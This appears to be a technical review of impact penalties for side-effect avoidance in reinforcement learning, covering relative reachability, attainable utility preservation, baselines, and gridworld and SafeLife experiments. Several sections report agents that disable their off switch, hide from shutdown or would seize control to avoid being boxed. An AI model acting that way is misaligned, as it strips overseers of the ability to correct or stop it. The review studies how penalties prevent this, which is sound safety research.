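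In a deterministic world, the future-task method also leads to the relative reachability penalty. If a task takes the agent n steps and an idle agent m, the credit for that task is min(γⁿ, γᵐ). The shortfall from full credit is γᵐ − min(γⁿ, γᵐ), which equals max(γᵐ − γⁿ, 0), the task's term in relative reachability. Krakovna told AXRP that she found this reassuring because her original formula had been somewhat ad hoc.

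The future-task method and relative reachability create different incentives when the environment is random. Suppose an idle agent has a 50% chance of being able to do some future task. The future-task method treats whether the agent can do the task as independent of whether the idle agent can, so an agent that does nothing gets credit with probability 0.25. The agent can raise this to 0.5 by making sure the task is possible, which gives it a reason to interfere. Relative reachability gives it no such reason, because it compares the two agents' chances of being able to do the task, and both are 0.5 if the agent does nothing.

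The common form lets a designer change one ingredient at a time, for example by giving more weight to states that people care about, or by combining the reachability of states with absolute differences. Overman and Bayati replace the values Vₓ with scores from any source, such as a smaller language model that rates the safety of each action, and add up the absolute differences from the baseline action's scores. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna expected a good impact measure to keep some comparison of available options, but was much less sure that the existing baselines would last.

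### Empowerment and swapped objects

Empowerment is an older measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. It is the highest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the future state, which is how much one could learn about the actions by observing that state. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about in a given number of steps. An agent that can bring about eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits.

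A designer might therefore penalise any drop in empowerment compared with the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues object that this penalty could miss the destruction of one option if the agent also creates another. For example, an agent that replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase may have as many reachable states as before, and so incur no penalty for destroying the sushi.

In the room with two vases, suppose the second vase would have broken by default, but the agent saved it and broke the first. From the baseline, the agent could reach two states, one with only the second vase broken and one with both broken. From the actual state it can also reach two, one with only the first broken and one with both broken. Empowerment is 1 bit in each case, so the difference is zero. Relative reachability is 1/4, because one of the four possible states, with only the second vase broken, is reachable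 from the baseline but not from the actual state.

In the value-difference form, relative reachability applies f to each state separately and then adds up the results, so a new option can't cancel a lost one. Empowerment adds up the options first and compares only the totals.

Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes actions. If the designer redefines one action as two moves in a row, the agent can bring about more states in the same number of actions, although its abilities haven't changed. They were responding to Amodei and colleagues, who proposed minimising empowerment because an agent with more control can do more damage. Maximising empowerment would instead encourage the agent to interfere with anything that reduces its options.

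### Counting losses, gains or both

Relative reachability counts only losses, while attainable utility also counts gains. Counting gains seems odd at first, since nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to do what people want. One reader of TurnTrout's post asked why accidentally helping a goal should be as bad as accidentally harming it.

Turner and colleagues answer with the case of shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch a factory robot off to correct its reward function. Shutdown would reduce all its attainable utilities to 0, so hiding is a gain compared with the default, and a measure that counts only losses leaves it free of charge. With an average attainable utility of 0.8 for a running robot, the deviations are:

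| What happens by default | What the robot does | Losses only | Losses and gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Accepts it | 0 | 0 |
| Shutdown | Hides | 0 | 0.8 |
| The robot keeps running | Switches itself off | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Turner and colleagues want the robot to accept shutdown without having a reason to shut itself down, and counting both achieves this. Another reader of the post asked about an agent that could seize control just before people put it in a box. The reader expected accepting the box to incur the larger penalty, because it greatly reduces what the agent can do. TurnTrout replied that seizing control incurs the larger penalty, because the penalty compares each action with doing nothing, and an agent that does nothing ends up in the box.

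Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support this argument. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses in reachability or attainable utility disabled their off switch, while agents penalized for both losses and gains did not.

But counting gains penalises preventing damage as much as causing it. If a robot catches a falling vase, the attainable utility of every goal that needs the vase rises by as much as it would fall if the robot broke a vase that was safe. The penalty for preventing an accident therefore grows with the value of what the accident would destroy. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising gains can keep an agent from making desirable changes. Overman and Bayati's method also penalises gains. If a safety overseer rates the baseline action 0.5, an action it rates 0.9 adds as much to the penalty as one it rates 0.1.

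A commenter on TurnTrout's post also questioned the shutdown case. In the gridworld, the off switch might be a signal from a supervisor, which the agent should obey, or an obstacle, which it should remove. Both have the same effect on the agent's prospects, so a measure based on attainable utility can't distinguish them. The same commenter worried that an agent penalized for gains in attainable utility will settle for worse solutions than safety requires.

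The disagreement is partly about how to interpret a gain in the agent's abilities. When a robot catches a vase, the gain mostly benefits its owner, but when an AI invents a powerful algorithm that would help with almost any goal, most of the gain goes to the AI, which is why TurnTrout counts the invention as a large impact. A measure that counts only losses does not penalize the AI for gathering power as long as it closes off no options in doing so.

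*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* defends a similar choice. Its definition of an adviser's power counts the ability to derail somebody as much as the ability to help them. The paper rightly argues that this suits measuring a threat, but an impact penalty also has to leave the agent useful.

The summary function could also count gains at, say, a tenth of the rate of losses. This reduced rate might still deter the agent from avoiding shutdown, which affects nearly all goals, without preventing it from catching a vase, which affects only the few goals that involve the vase. However, it would also penalise the agent for picking up a generally useful tool, which it might need for its task. In a later review of the post, TurnTrout instead proposed penalising the agent only for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. In the common form, this means using the task reward as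 the only source of value and setting f(z) = max(−z, 0).

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) derived a penalty formula from the chance of a later correction. It uses f(z) = z, so gains reduce the penalty, and by this measure an agent that makes the average possible goal easier to achieve has done something good. But the derivation assumes that the agent can't influence when the correction comes, and in the shutdown case it can. The argument for penalizing gains is therefore strongest where nothing else protects the off switch. If the designers can secure the switch by other means, penalizing only losses has less of a downside.

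### Why a large impact need not be a harmful one

None of these formulas distinguishes good changes from bad ones unless the designer builds in the distinction. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that runs a chemical plant and earns reward in proportion to the plant's output. Several reactions make the same product but leave different waste, and the impact penalty is proportional to the mass of waste released, compared with an idle plant. Suppose the AI can choose between two reactions, again with invented numbers.

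| Choice | Output | Waste | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction A | 10 | 1 tonne, toxic | 10 − λ |
| Reaction B | 10 | 5 tonnes, all oxygen | 10 − 5λ |
| Stand idle | 0 | none | 0 |

The designer wants the harmless reaction B, but the AI prefers reaction A at any λ between 0 and 10 and shuts the plant at any λ above 10. No λ works because the penalty measures only how large a change is, and the harm depends on what kind of change it is. The penalty would also discourage an AI from capturing carbon dioxide while doing its job, even if it found a free way to do so, because capturing it also departs from the baseline.

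Lindner and colleagues reply that a value-difference measure can include the missing information if its value functions reflect what the designer cares about. Suppose the penalty uses one auxiliary goal, keeping fish alive in the river, whose attainable utility is 1 if the plant is idle or runs reaction B and 0 if it runs reaction A. Reaction A then scores 10 − λ and reaction B scores 10, so the AI chooses reaction B for every positive λ.

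This works for the waste, but how well it works for the carbon depends on the summary function. Suppose a second goal, growing crops nearby, becomes slightly easier when the plant captures carbon. With absolute differences, the AI is penalized for this improvement as much as for an equal deterioration, however well the designer has chosen the goal. If only losses count, capturing carbon adds no penalty, but the AI has no reason to do it. Only a function that subtracts gains from the penalty would encourage it, and such a function would also reward the AI for avoiding shutdown if shutdown would reduce its attainable utilities to zero.

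A deeper limit, which Lindner and colleagues acknowledge, is that someone has to write the value functions. To distinguish all harmful changes from harmless ones, these functions would have to approximate the designer's preferences about the whole environment. An impact penalty was supposed to make that specification unnecessary, and a designer can get value functions wrong as easily as a reward function.

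Krakovna has come to a similar view. She told AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values, and gave Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the loss may be serious if it is special in some way. The physical change is nearly the same in both cases, so the measure needs some information about what people want. She suggested putting that information into the description of states or into the weights wₓ, which the paper on relative reachability proposes learning from human feedback.

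It is then less clear why a designer should use an impact penalty instead of having the agent learn people's values directly. Krakovna said she wasn't certain. One advantage she saw was that the penalty would be a separate part of the reward function with a known purpose, so people could more easily understand what the agent had learned.

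## Tests of baselines and deviation measures in combination

Between 2018 and 2020, two groups trained agents with different baselines and deviation measures to see which faults each combination produced. Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the main choices, while Turner and colleagues started from AUP and mostly changed one choice at a time. Both groups used gridworlds small enough to store a separate value for every state and action.

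### Every combination in four environments

Krakovna and colleagues combined the starting-state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They ran the two reachability measures with discounting (γ = 0.99) and without it. They tried relative reachability and attainable utility with a summary function that counts only losses and with one that also counts gains. They omitted undiscounted attainable utility because of problems with convergence. This left eight versions of the deviation measure for each baseline, or 24 penalties. Every penalty with the stepwise baseline included inaction rollouts.

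The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q-values and updates an entry after every move. They acted at random at first, became steadily less random over 9,000 episodes, and then chose the action with the highest Q-value for another 1,000. They also learned which states could be reached from which others, starting with every state recorded as unreachable from every other and adding connections as they moved. A perfect simulator supplied the outcome of doing nothing.

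Each environment also has a performance function that scores behaviour by the designer's true preferences. The agent never observes this function. For each penalty in each environment, the researchers tried eight values of λ between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best true performance over the last 100 episodes. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds and scaled them so that 1 stands for the desired behaviour and 0 for the fault.

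The table groups penalties with the same results. "Pass" means the agent avoided the fault: taking the sushi, putting the rescued vase back, pushing the box into the corner, or disabling the off switch.

| Baseline | Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability, both versions | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Starting state | Relative reachability and attainable utility, all versions | fail | pass | pass | pass |
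| Inaction | Unreachability, discounted | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Inaction | Unreachability, undiscounted | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Inaction | Relative reachability, losses and gains, both versions | pass | fail | pass | pass |
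| Inaction | Attainable utility, losses only | pass | mixed | pass | fail |
| Inaction | Attainable utility, losses and gains | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability, both versions | pass | pass | fail | not run |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability and attainable utility, all versions | pass | pass | pass | not run |

The starting-state baseline causes the failures in the sushi environment because it counts the eaten meal as a deviation. The inaction baseline causes the failures in the vase environment, but only when combined with a measure that penalises rescuing the vase, such as a discounted measure or one that counts gains.

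In the box environment, unreachability fails with all three baselines because the penalty is the same wherever the agent pushes the box. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* describes the deviation measure as a filter for the properties of the baseline. A suitable measure can suppress interference or offsetting, but changing the baseline did not prevent the failure in the box environment.

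The off-switch failures come from counting only losses, since staying on costs the agent no options compared with being shut down.

Krakovna and colleagues concluded that the best penalties in the first three environments were relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, and undiscounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline. In the fourth environment, an agent penalized with undiscounted relative reachability and the inaction baseline disables the off switch if the penalty counts only losses, and the version that also counts gains fails in the vase environment. No penalty that the researchers tested in all four environments passed all of them. Penalties with the stepwise baseline might have, but the researchers' implementation of rollouts assumed a deterministic world, and the off-switch environment isn't deterministic.

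The off-switch result also depends on how the environment represents shutdown. In this environment, shutdown ends the episode. In an older gridworld where an interrupted agent only gets stuck, the difference between the two summary functions did not appear.

### Seven agents on five levels

Turner and colleagues used five levels. Options is the box environment, Offset is the vase on the belt, and Correction is the off-switch environment, which they introduced. In Damage, the agent should not bump into a human who paces back and forth across its route. In Interference, which plays the same role as the sushi belt, the agent should not block a pallet on its way to a human.

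For each trial, the researchers generated 30 auxiliary goals by giving every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about crates or humans. The agent learned the Q-values of these goals over 6,000 episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000. By default, the researchers set γ to 0.996 and λ to 0.67. Five of the seven agents were planners, which used a perfect model to look nine steps ahead and included inaction rollouts up to the ninth time step in their penalties. The other two, Standard and Model-free AUP, learned by trial and error.

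An agent earned 1 for completing the task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, though it didn't observe the loss. Finishing with the side effect therefore scored −1, worse than the 0 for standing still. In Correction, the agent couldn't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome was to leave the task unfinished.

| Agent | Difference from AUP | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
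|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | none | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | inaction baseline, losses only, one goal per state, λ = 0.2 | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Standard | no penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | one-step comparison, no rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Starting state AUP | starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
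| Inaction AUP | inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Decrease AUP | losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

AUP uses the stepwise baseline with rollouts and counts both losses and gains. Most of the other rows change one of these choices, so their failures are easy to trace to that change. The inaction baseline leads Inaction AUP to put the vase back on the belt, and the starting-state baseline leads Starting state AUP to block the pallet. Decrease AUP disables the off switch because it counts only losses.

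Model-free AUP and Starting state AUP also disable the off switch unless λ is above 1, because both compare disabling it with a state in which the agent is still running and could disable it later.

Relative reachability differs from AUP in four ways, so its two failures don't by themselves count against measuring reachability. The results for the single-change agents better explain the failures, since the inaction baseline is enough to cause the one in Offset and counting only losses is enough to cause the one in Correction. Turner and colleagues therefore expected relative reachability to pass all five levels if it had AUP's baseline and summary function. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) makes the same prediction without the "we expect". Krakovna and colleagues' results support the prediction for the box, the vase and interference, where relative reachability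 with those two choices passed. They didn't test that combination on the off switch, and they had no counterpart to Damage.

### Agreement between the two studies

The two groups wrote their code separately and reached nearly the same results. In both studies, the starting-state baseline led to interference, the inaction baseline led to offsetting when the measure was discounted, and agents with the inaction baseline disabled the off switch when the measure counted only losses. The results also matched predictions that a commenter had published when proposing such a study, according to *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*. This makes it less likely that the results came from a coding error or that the explanations were fitted to them afterward.

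The studies aren't fully independent, however. They share three environments, and each group thanked a member of the other for feedback. Turner and colleagues also chose their relative reachability settings to match the earlier results.

The two studies disagree about one case. With the starting-state baseline, agents left the off switch alone in the first study and disabled it in the second. Krakovna and colleagues think their agents left it alone probably because disabling it is irreversible. The difference may also come from the rollouts. Starting state AUP simulates waiting, predicts that it will be shut down, and counts this as a loss of everything it could attain at the start. The starting-state penalties in the first study had no rollouts, so an agent could let the episode end without being penalized for the coming shutdown. The penalty weight λ may matter too, since Starting state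 AUP left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and the first study tried values up to 300.

### Passes with accidental causes

Some of the passes are weak evidence that the penalty works. Unreachability with the starting-state baseline passes the sushi test only because its penalty is always at the maximum, so the agent has no more reason to leave the food alone than an agent with no penalty.

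The starting-state baseline passes the vase test because the vase happened to be whole at the start. If the episode had begun with a broken vase for the agent to mend, the same baseline would have given it an incentive to break the vase again. Attainable utility with the inaction baseline and losses only avoided offsetting some of the time, which surprised Krakovna and colleagues, who attributed it to what were probably convergence problems.

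An agent without a penalty also does well on the tests for interference and offsetting. It scored 0.8 in the sushi environment and 0.98 in the vase environment, and the unpenalised agent Standard passed both Offset and Interference. These tests can therefore only reveal faults that a penalty introduces. A penalty is shown to be useful only when an agent with it passes a test that an unpenalised agent fails, such as the box, Damage or the off switch.

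### How far the results reach

Krakovna and colleagues tuned λ on true performance, so a penalty passed if any of the eight weights produced the desired behaviour. A failure is therefore more informative than a pass, because it means that none of the weights worked. The researchers also tuned λ separately for each environment, so a penalty that needed a weight of 0.1 in one and 300 in another could pass both. Outside a test, a designer has no true performance function for tuning λ, and Overman and Bayati point out that AUP has no principled method for choosing λ to meet a given safety target.

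The tests in the sushi and vase environments can detect even a weak incentive to take the sushi or put the vase back, but they don't measure how strong that incentive is. Neither environment subtracts reward for moving, and the agent loses no task reward by doing either of these things, so even a very small impact penalty can lead to failure. A small negative reward for each move might have been enough to outweigh the incentive.

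Both studies relied on perfect models, but Model-free AUP passed four of the five levels without one, failing only the level with a delayed effect. The assumption that the world is deterministic is a more serious limitation. In the first study, the program updated reachability as though a move that had once led to a state would always lead there. The results are therefore weak evidence about places where people and objects behave unpredictably.

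The levels are also tiny. *Attainable Utility Preservation*, a later post on the gridworld results, notes that Correction has only about 19 states. In the levels with crates, vases and humans, the agent causes damage by touching something nearby, which tends to change what the agent can do afterwards. According to a 2021 addition to the post, problems are more likely when an agent doesn't act through a body, because effects on the other side of the world may not change its attainable utilities at all.

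The researchers built or chose these environments to reveal faults they already knew about. Krakovna and colleagues present their results as a proof of concept and describe avoiding these faults as a "bare minimum", since there may be others they hadn't considered. In 2022, Turner and colleagues acknowledged that AUP had been designed to pass its test cases.

### Later tests

No independent group appears to have rerun either comparison. Naiff and Goel's review restates the arguments about interference and offsetting but doesn't replicate the experiments. Later benchmarks mostly address other questions. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife partly because both measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then applied AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. *Task Success Is Not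 Enough* measures how often language-model agents cause side effects, not whether a penalty prevents them.

The 2022 paper by Turner and colleagues includes a fairer test of AUP on two of the old levels, Options and Damage. An agent acts for ten steps on the reward its designers specified. The program then reveals a "true" reward function that the agent has never seen and calculates the most the agent could still earn under it. The agent's score combines this with the true reward from the first ten steps. Over 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions, AUP scored higher than an agent without a penalty 780 times on Options but only 493 times, or about half, on Damage. The Damage result means that avoiding the human did not reliably keep the agent's other options open, as the argument for using random goals assumed it would. It doesn't mean that AUP fails to protect the human, because a random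 reward function gives the human no special importance.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* comes closest to an outside test. It combines the stepwise baseline with random auxiliary goals in new gridworlds, where an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and can smash the large water vats in its way. In the simplest room, adding a penalty raised the share of vats that survived from 4% to 99.5%.

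In another room, a person is trapped inside a vat. An agent without a penalty rescued the person 98.7% of the time, but only because the vat stood on its shortest route. Adding the penalty reduced the rescue rate to 0.3%, since the task reward gave the agent nothing for freeing the person and smashing the vat counted as a side effect. Adding a further reward for helping others raised the rate to 99.8%.

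The researchers also built a room to test whether the agent would take a detour to spare a second vat during a rescue. The agent takes the detour in the path they show, but on average 52% of the vats survived with both the penalty and the helping reward, compared with 56% with the helping reward alone. The study used only one baseline and one deviation measure, so it can't separate their effects.

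## Choosing auxiliary goals

Ideally, the auxiliary goals in a penalty based on attainable utility would include the reward function that people will turn out to want, but a designer who could write that function down wouldn't need a penalty. The designer therefore has to use other goals as proxies for it.

For reversible actions, almost any list will do. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* proves that if the agent can always get from one state to another in k steps or fewer, and back again in k steps or fewer, then moving between them changes the attainable utility of any goal by at most

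(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

provided that rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.996 and k = 3, the limit is about 3, while attainable utility can be as high as 250. The limit applies to the unknown goal as well as to the listed ones. Irreversible actions have no such limit. They may ruin the unknown goal, and the agent then incurs a large penalty only if they also do serious damage to goals on the list.

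### Why five random goals were enough

Designers who use unrelated goals assume that attainable utilities mostly rise and fall together. Turner and colleagues varied the number of random goals in their gridworlds and found that five were enough, which they take as evidence for this assumption. They argue that if attainable utilities moved independently, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects".

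A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the agent can come to rest in any of 40 states, and pushing a crate into a corner leaves it only 20 of them. With γ close to 1, the attainable utility of a random goal depends mainly on the highest-reward state where the agent can stay. The push has a 1/2 probability of removing that state and so lowering the goal's attainable utility. With five random goals, the probability that it does this to at least one is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%.

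The average loss is small because the next-best state is usually nearly as good. The expected reward of the best available state falls by 2.4%, from 40/41 to 20/21. At the default penalty weight of 0.67, the push would still lower the agent's return by about 0.016, whereas each extra step towards a reward of 1 lowers it by only 0.004, so even a weak signal can make a short detour worthwhile.

In this calculation, the number of goals a designer needs depends on how many options the agent loses, regardless of how much people care about them. If a change closed off 1% of the states, all five goals would keep their full value about 95% of the time, even if that 1% contained everything people cared about. The result is therefore good evidence that the side effects in these levels cut off a large part of a very small world, but much weaker evidence that random goals reflect human preferences.

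### Goals drawn from the designer's uncertainty

In the 2022 model by Turner and colleagues, a human eventually reveals the correct reward function. This suggests a principled choice of auxiliary goals, namely the reward functions that might prove correct, each weighted by its probability. Call this probability distribution 𝒟. Suppose 𝒟 gives a 5% chance to a reward function whose attainable utility is 10 with an intact vase and 0 without one. Breaking the vase then lowers the average attainable utility by 0.5. If 𝒟 leaves that function out and no other function needs the vase, breaking it carries no penalty, however soon the correction is likely to come.

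Independent random rewards correspond to a designer who knows nothing about the correct goal. Every state then has the same average reward, so the agent should just preserve as much attainable utility as it can. Turner and colleagues admit that 𝒟 is hard to specify in practice, and they regard existing side-effect methods as ways to get sensible behaviour without depending much on 𝒟.

Their test of AUP on 1,000 unseen random goals partly supports this view. On Options, AUP outperformed an agent without a penalty by an average of 15.59 and a median of 10.27. On Damage, the average lead was 1.22 but the median was −0.03, so the average lead came from large gains on a minority of goals. Turner and colleagues were unsure why. One possibility is that removing the human makes some random goals easier to pursue, because a pacing human keeps changing the state and prevents the agent from staying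 in the one with the highest reward.

They also scored the agents on a reward function that penalises the side effect and on its exact opposite, which rewards the side effect. AUP led by 472 on Options and 495 on Damage under the first, and trailed by only 2 and 20 under the second. This asymmetry makes sense when the effect is irreversible, because an agent that has left the crate alone can still push it into the corner if its designers turn out to want that, but can't get it out again afterwards.

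### A learned goal in SafeLife

Giving every state its own random reward is practical only when there are few states. SafeLife, the environment based on the Game of Life, has billions, so an agent could never learn the Q-values of such a goal. Wainwright and Eckersley had proposed SafeLife as a benchmark for side-effect methods, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* was the first attempt to test AUP on it.

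The agent sees a window of 25 × 25 cells around itself. It can move, create or destroy a neighbouring cell, or do nothing. Fragile green patterns lie around the board, and the task reward takes no account of them. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent. An agent that disturbs nothing scores 0, and each disturbed pattern adds roughly 4. The researchers used four tasks:

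- In append-still-easy, the agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked areas.
- Append-still is the same task with more green cells in the way.
- Append-spawn adds spawners, which produce yellow cells at random.
- In prune-still-easy, the agent earns reward for removing red cells.

To get an auxiliary goal, the researchers let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and saved the images it saw. They used these images to train a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each image, here into a single number, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the image from it. That number became the auxiliary reward, without anyone choosing what it should represent.

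The researchers trained a network for a further million steps to estimate the Q-values of this one goal. They then froze the network and trained the agent on the task reward minus the AUP penalty for 3.9 million steps, while raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1. They raised it gradually because an agent that faces a heavy penalty before it has learned the task may stop acting.

The comparison agent learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, without a penalty. The AUP agent used the same algorithm.

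| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 28% | higher |
| append-still | 63% | lower |
| append-spawn | 39% | 11% higher |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about the same |

The researchers tuned their settings only on append-still-easy, so the other three results are more informative. They also tested the agents on the training boards, and AUP's results varied depending on which boards the program generated.

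With a cruder penalty, proportional to the number of cells that differed from the start, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP on append-still and prune-still-easy, but earned less reward. The fewer side effects are unsurprising, because nothing in those tasks changes by itself, so the cruder penalty is nearly the same as the side-effect score. On append-spawn, where yellow cells keep appearing, the agent with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. The comparison favours AUP in changing environments, where the starting-state baseline was likely to fail.

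Another version skipped the autoencoder and used a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image. It matched plain PPO on prune-still-easy and did slightly worse than AUP on append-still. On append-spawn it earned as much reward as AUP and cut side effects by 48%. So even an arbitrary goal can help, but not reliably.

### One goal against several

A single auxiliary goal worked better than many, which was the most surprising result because adding goals had reduced side effects in the small gridworlds. The researchers tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 goals on append-still-easy, and performance was poor with more than two. With one goal and the other default settings, the agent earned 98% of PPO's reward in these runs and caused just over half the side effects that PPO did.

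The researchers suspect that destroying patterns lowers the attainable utility of most goals, so any one of them is enough as the auxiliary goal. This is the earlier correlation argument applied to a much larger world. They couldn't explain why using more goals gave worse results.

The comparison may not have tested a more varied set of goals. According to the paper's description, the encoder still produced only one number in these runs. The extra goals would then have been copies of the same goal, differing at most by a constant factor, each with its own separately trained network.

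In runs where the encoder produced 4, 16 or 64 numbers, side effects usually increased with the size of the encoding, and the training curves show that the resulting goals were harder to learn. A goal protects the environment only if the agent has a good estimate of how well it could pursue that goal, which may be too hard to estimate when the goal is random or complicated. The one encouraging exception was an encoding of 16 numbers, which showed signs of reducing side effects without reducing reward when every episode took place on a new board.

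The penalty may also have helped for a reason unrelated to side effects. Once the AUP agent began training on its task, it learned faster than PPO had, so the researchers wondered whether the penalty was acting as a hint about how to play. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to another environment without knowing what the encoder's number represented.

### Every state as a possible future task

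The future-task method of Krakovna and colleagues needs neither an encoder nor hand-picked goals. It treats every state as the goal of a possible future task and gives each task equal probability, so F(i) = 1/|S|. A task gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches its goal state and 0 before then. Krakovna and colleagues expect these simple tasks to cover more complicated ones, since an agent that has kept two vases intact for two separate tasks can also do a task that needs both. According to Turner and colleagues, the method is approximately the 2022 model with a uniform 𝒟 over reward functions that each reward a single state.

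In the two-state sushi world, the sushi is on the belt in state x₀ and has been eaten in state x₁. The agent gains by interfering whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1), and a uniform distribution always meets this condition.

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues added a reference agent, an imaginary second agent that has followed the baseline policy for the same number of steps. Both agents then head for the goal state. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the real agent gets the reward only when both have arrived. If the reference agent can't reach the goal, the real agent gets no reward for it, even if it has kept its own ability to get there.

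In the sushi world, the reference agent is in x₁ after the first step and can't get back to x₀. The task of reaching x₀ therefore drops out. With γ = 0.9 and equally likely tasks, the totals after the first state are:

| | Without the reference agent | With the reference agent |
|---|---|---|
| Let the human eat | γλF(1) = 0.45λ | γλF(1) = 0.45λ |
| Keep the sushi on the belt | γλ[F(0) + γF(1)] = 0.855λ | γ²λF(1) = 0.405λ |

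Keeping the sushi now scores lower, because an agent in x₀ is one step further from the only task that still counts. In deterministic worlds, the method with a reference agent creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

### Results of the future-task method

The experiments used five gridworlds. In this version of the sushi restaurant, taking the food requires a longer path, so the agent gives up task reward by taking it. Vase has a vase on the shortest path to the goal, and Box is the level where the agent can push a box into a corner. In the two Soko-coin levels, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent collects two or three coins and can save time by pushing boxes where it can't retrieve them. Collecting a coin makes it disappear, so the agent can't finish the task without doing something irreversible.

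Krakovna and colleagues compared their method with a reversibility reward, which the agent receives for remaining able to return to its starting state. They estimated the future-task reward from samples of ten possible tasks and chose the largest weight that still let the agent complete its current task.

The exact version of the method stores a separate value for every combination of state and goal. The approximate version uses a universal value function approximator (UVFA), a neural network that estimates how quickly the agent can get from a given state to a given goal. The table shows the average number of interferences (Sushi) or side effects (the other levels) per episode.

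| Level | No extra reward | Reversibility reward | Future tasks, exact, no reference agent | Future tasks, exact, with reference agent | Future tasks, UVFA, no reference agent | Future tasks, UVFA, with reference agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Soko-coin-2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
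| Soko-coin-3 | 3 | 3 | out of memory | out of memory | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The exact method with a reference agent behaved perfectly wherever it could run. The reversibility reward failed when the task itself was irreversible. An agent that collects a coin loses the whole reward, so it then has no incentive to avoid pushing the boxes.

The approximation is less reassuring. It left 12% of the side effects in Vase, 22% in Box, 27% in Soko-coin-2 and 35% in Soko-coin-3, and the share increased with the number of objects. Soko-coin-3 is a tiny puzzle, but it was already too large for the exact method. Krakovna and colleagues say the approximation shows "some promise", which seems about right.

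Reviewers of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues questioned its choice of goals. One imagined a robot walking through a museum and argued that the designer would need a future task for each statue. This isn't quite true with a uniform distribution over complete states, because knocking over any one statue rules out every state in which it is standing. That is half of all states if each statue can be standing or broken. But with a sample of ten goals, the objection partly holds once the robot has done some damage. After three statues are broken, only one or two of the ten goals are likely to remain attainable, so breaking a fourth can add little to the penalty.

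Another reviewer worried that an agent with eggs would never make breakfast, because it might need the eggs for a cake later. Whether this happens depends on the weight of the future-task reward. In the experiments, the researchers chose the weight by checking that the agent still did its task, which prevents this paralysis in an environment where they can run that check.

### Goals taken from training tasks or human feedback

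A uniform distribution also includes many goals that nobody would set. In a room with ten vases, each whole or broken, only one of the 1,024 possible arrangements has all ten whole, and as a goal it gets the same weight as any other. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution from human feedback instead, though they haven't tried it.

The form of the goals would still matter. Suppose people's feedback puts half the total weight on the state with ten whole vases and leaves the rest uniform. If the time needed to reach a state doesn't count, breaking the first vase makes about 75% of the weighted goals unattainable, compared with 50% under the uniform distribution. But breaking the second adds only about 12.5 percentage points instead of 25, because the favoured goal is already unattainable. Using a separate goal for each vase would avoid this drop.

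Turner and colleagues proposed using the agent's earlier training tasks as auxiliary goals. Suppose designers teach a factory robot to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets. When they later give it a more ambitious job, they can reuse the Q-values it learned for those tasks to calculate the impact penalty. The robot would incur penalties for damaging vases, making messes or interfering with the widget machine, even though nobody had listed these side effects.

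The advantage of this proposal over random goals is that the Q-values already exist and the goals have some connection with what people want from the robot. Its proposers speculated that a small set of such goals would be enough even when the agent can't observe the whole state. But the list covers only what the designers thought worth teaching. If none of the training tasks involved the factory's drains, for example, the robot could pour paint down them without penalty unless this also affected one of its tasks.

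### Other people's goals

All these goals measure what the agent itself can still do. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, replaced them with the goals of those who will use the environment next. When the agent finishes in state s′, it receives an additional reward of

α · Σ P(V) · V(s′), summed over the possible value functions V of other agents

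P(V) is the probability the designer assigns to each value function, and α is a "caring coefficient" that sets how much it counts. If the value functions all belong to the agent and γ = 1, this reduces to the simplest version of the future-task method.

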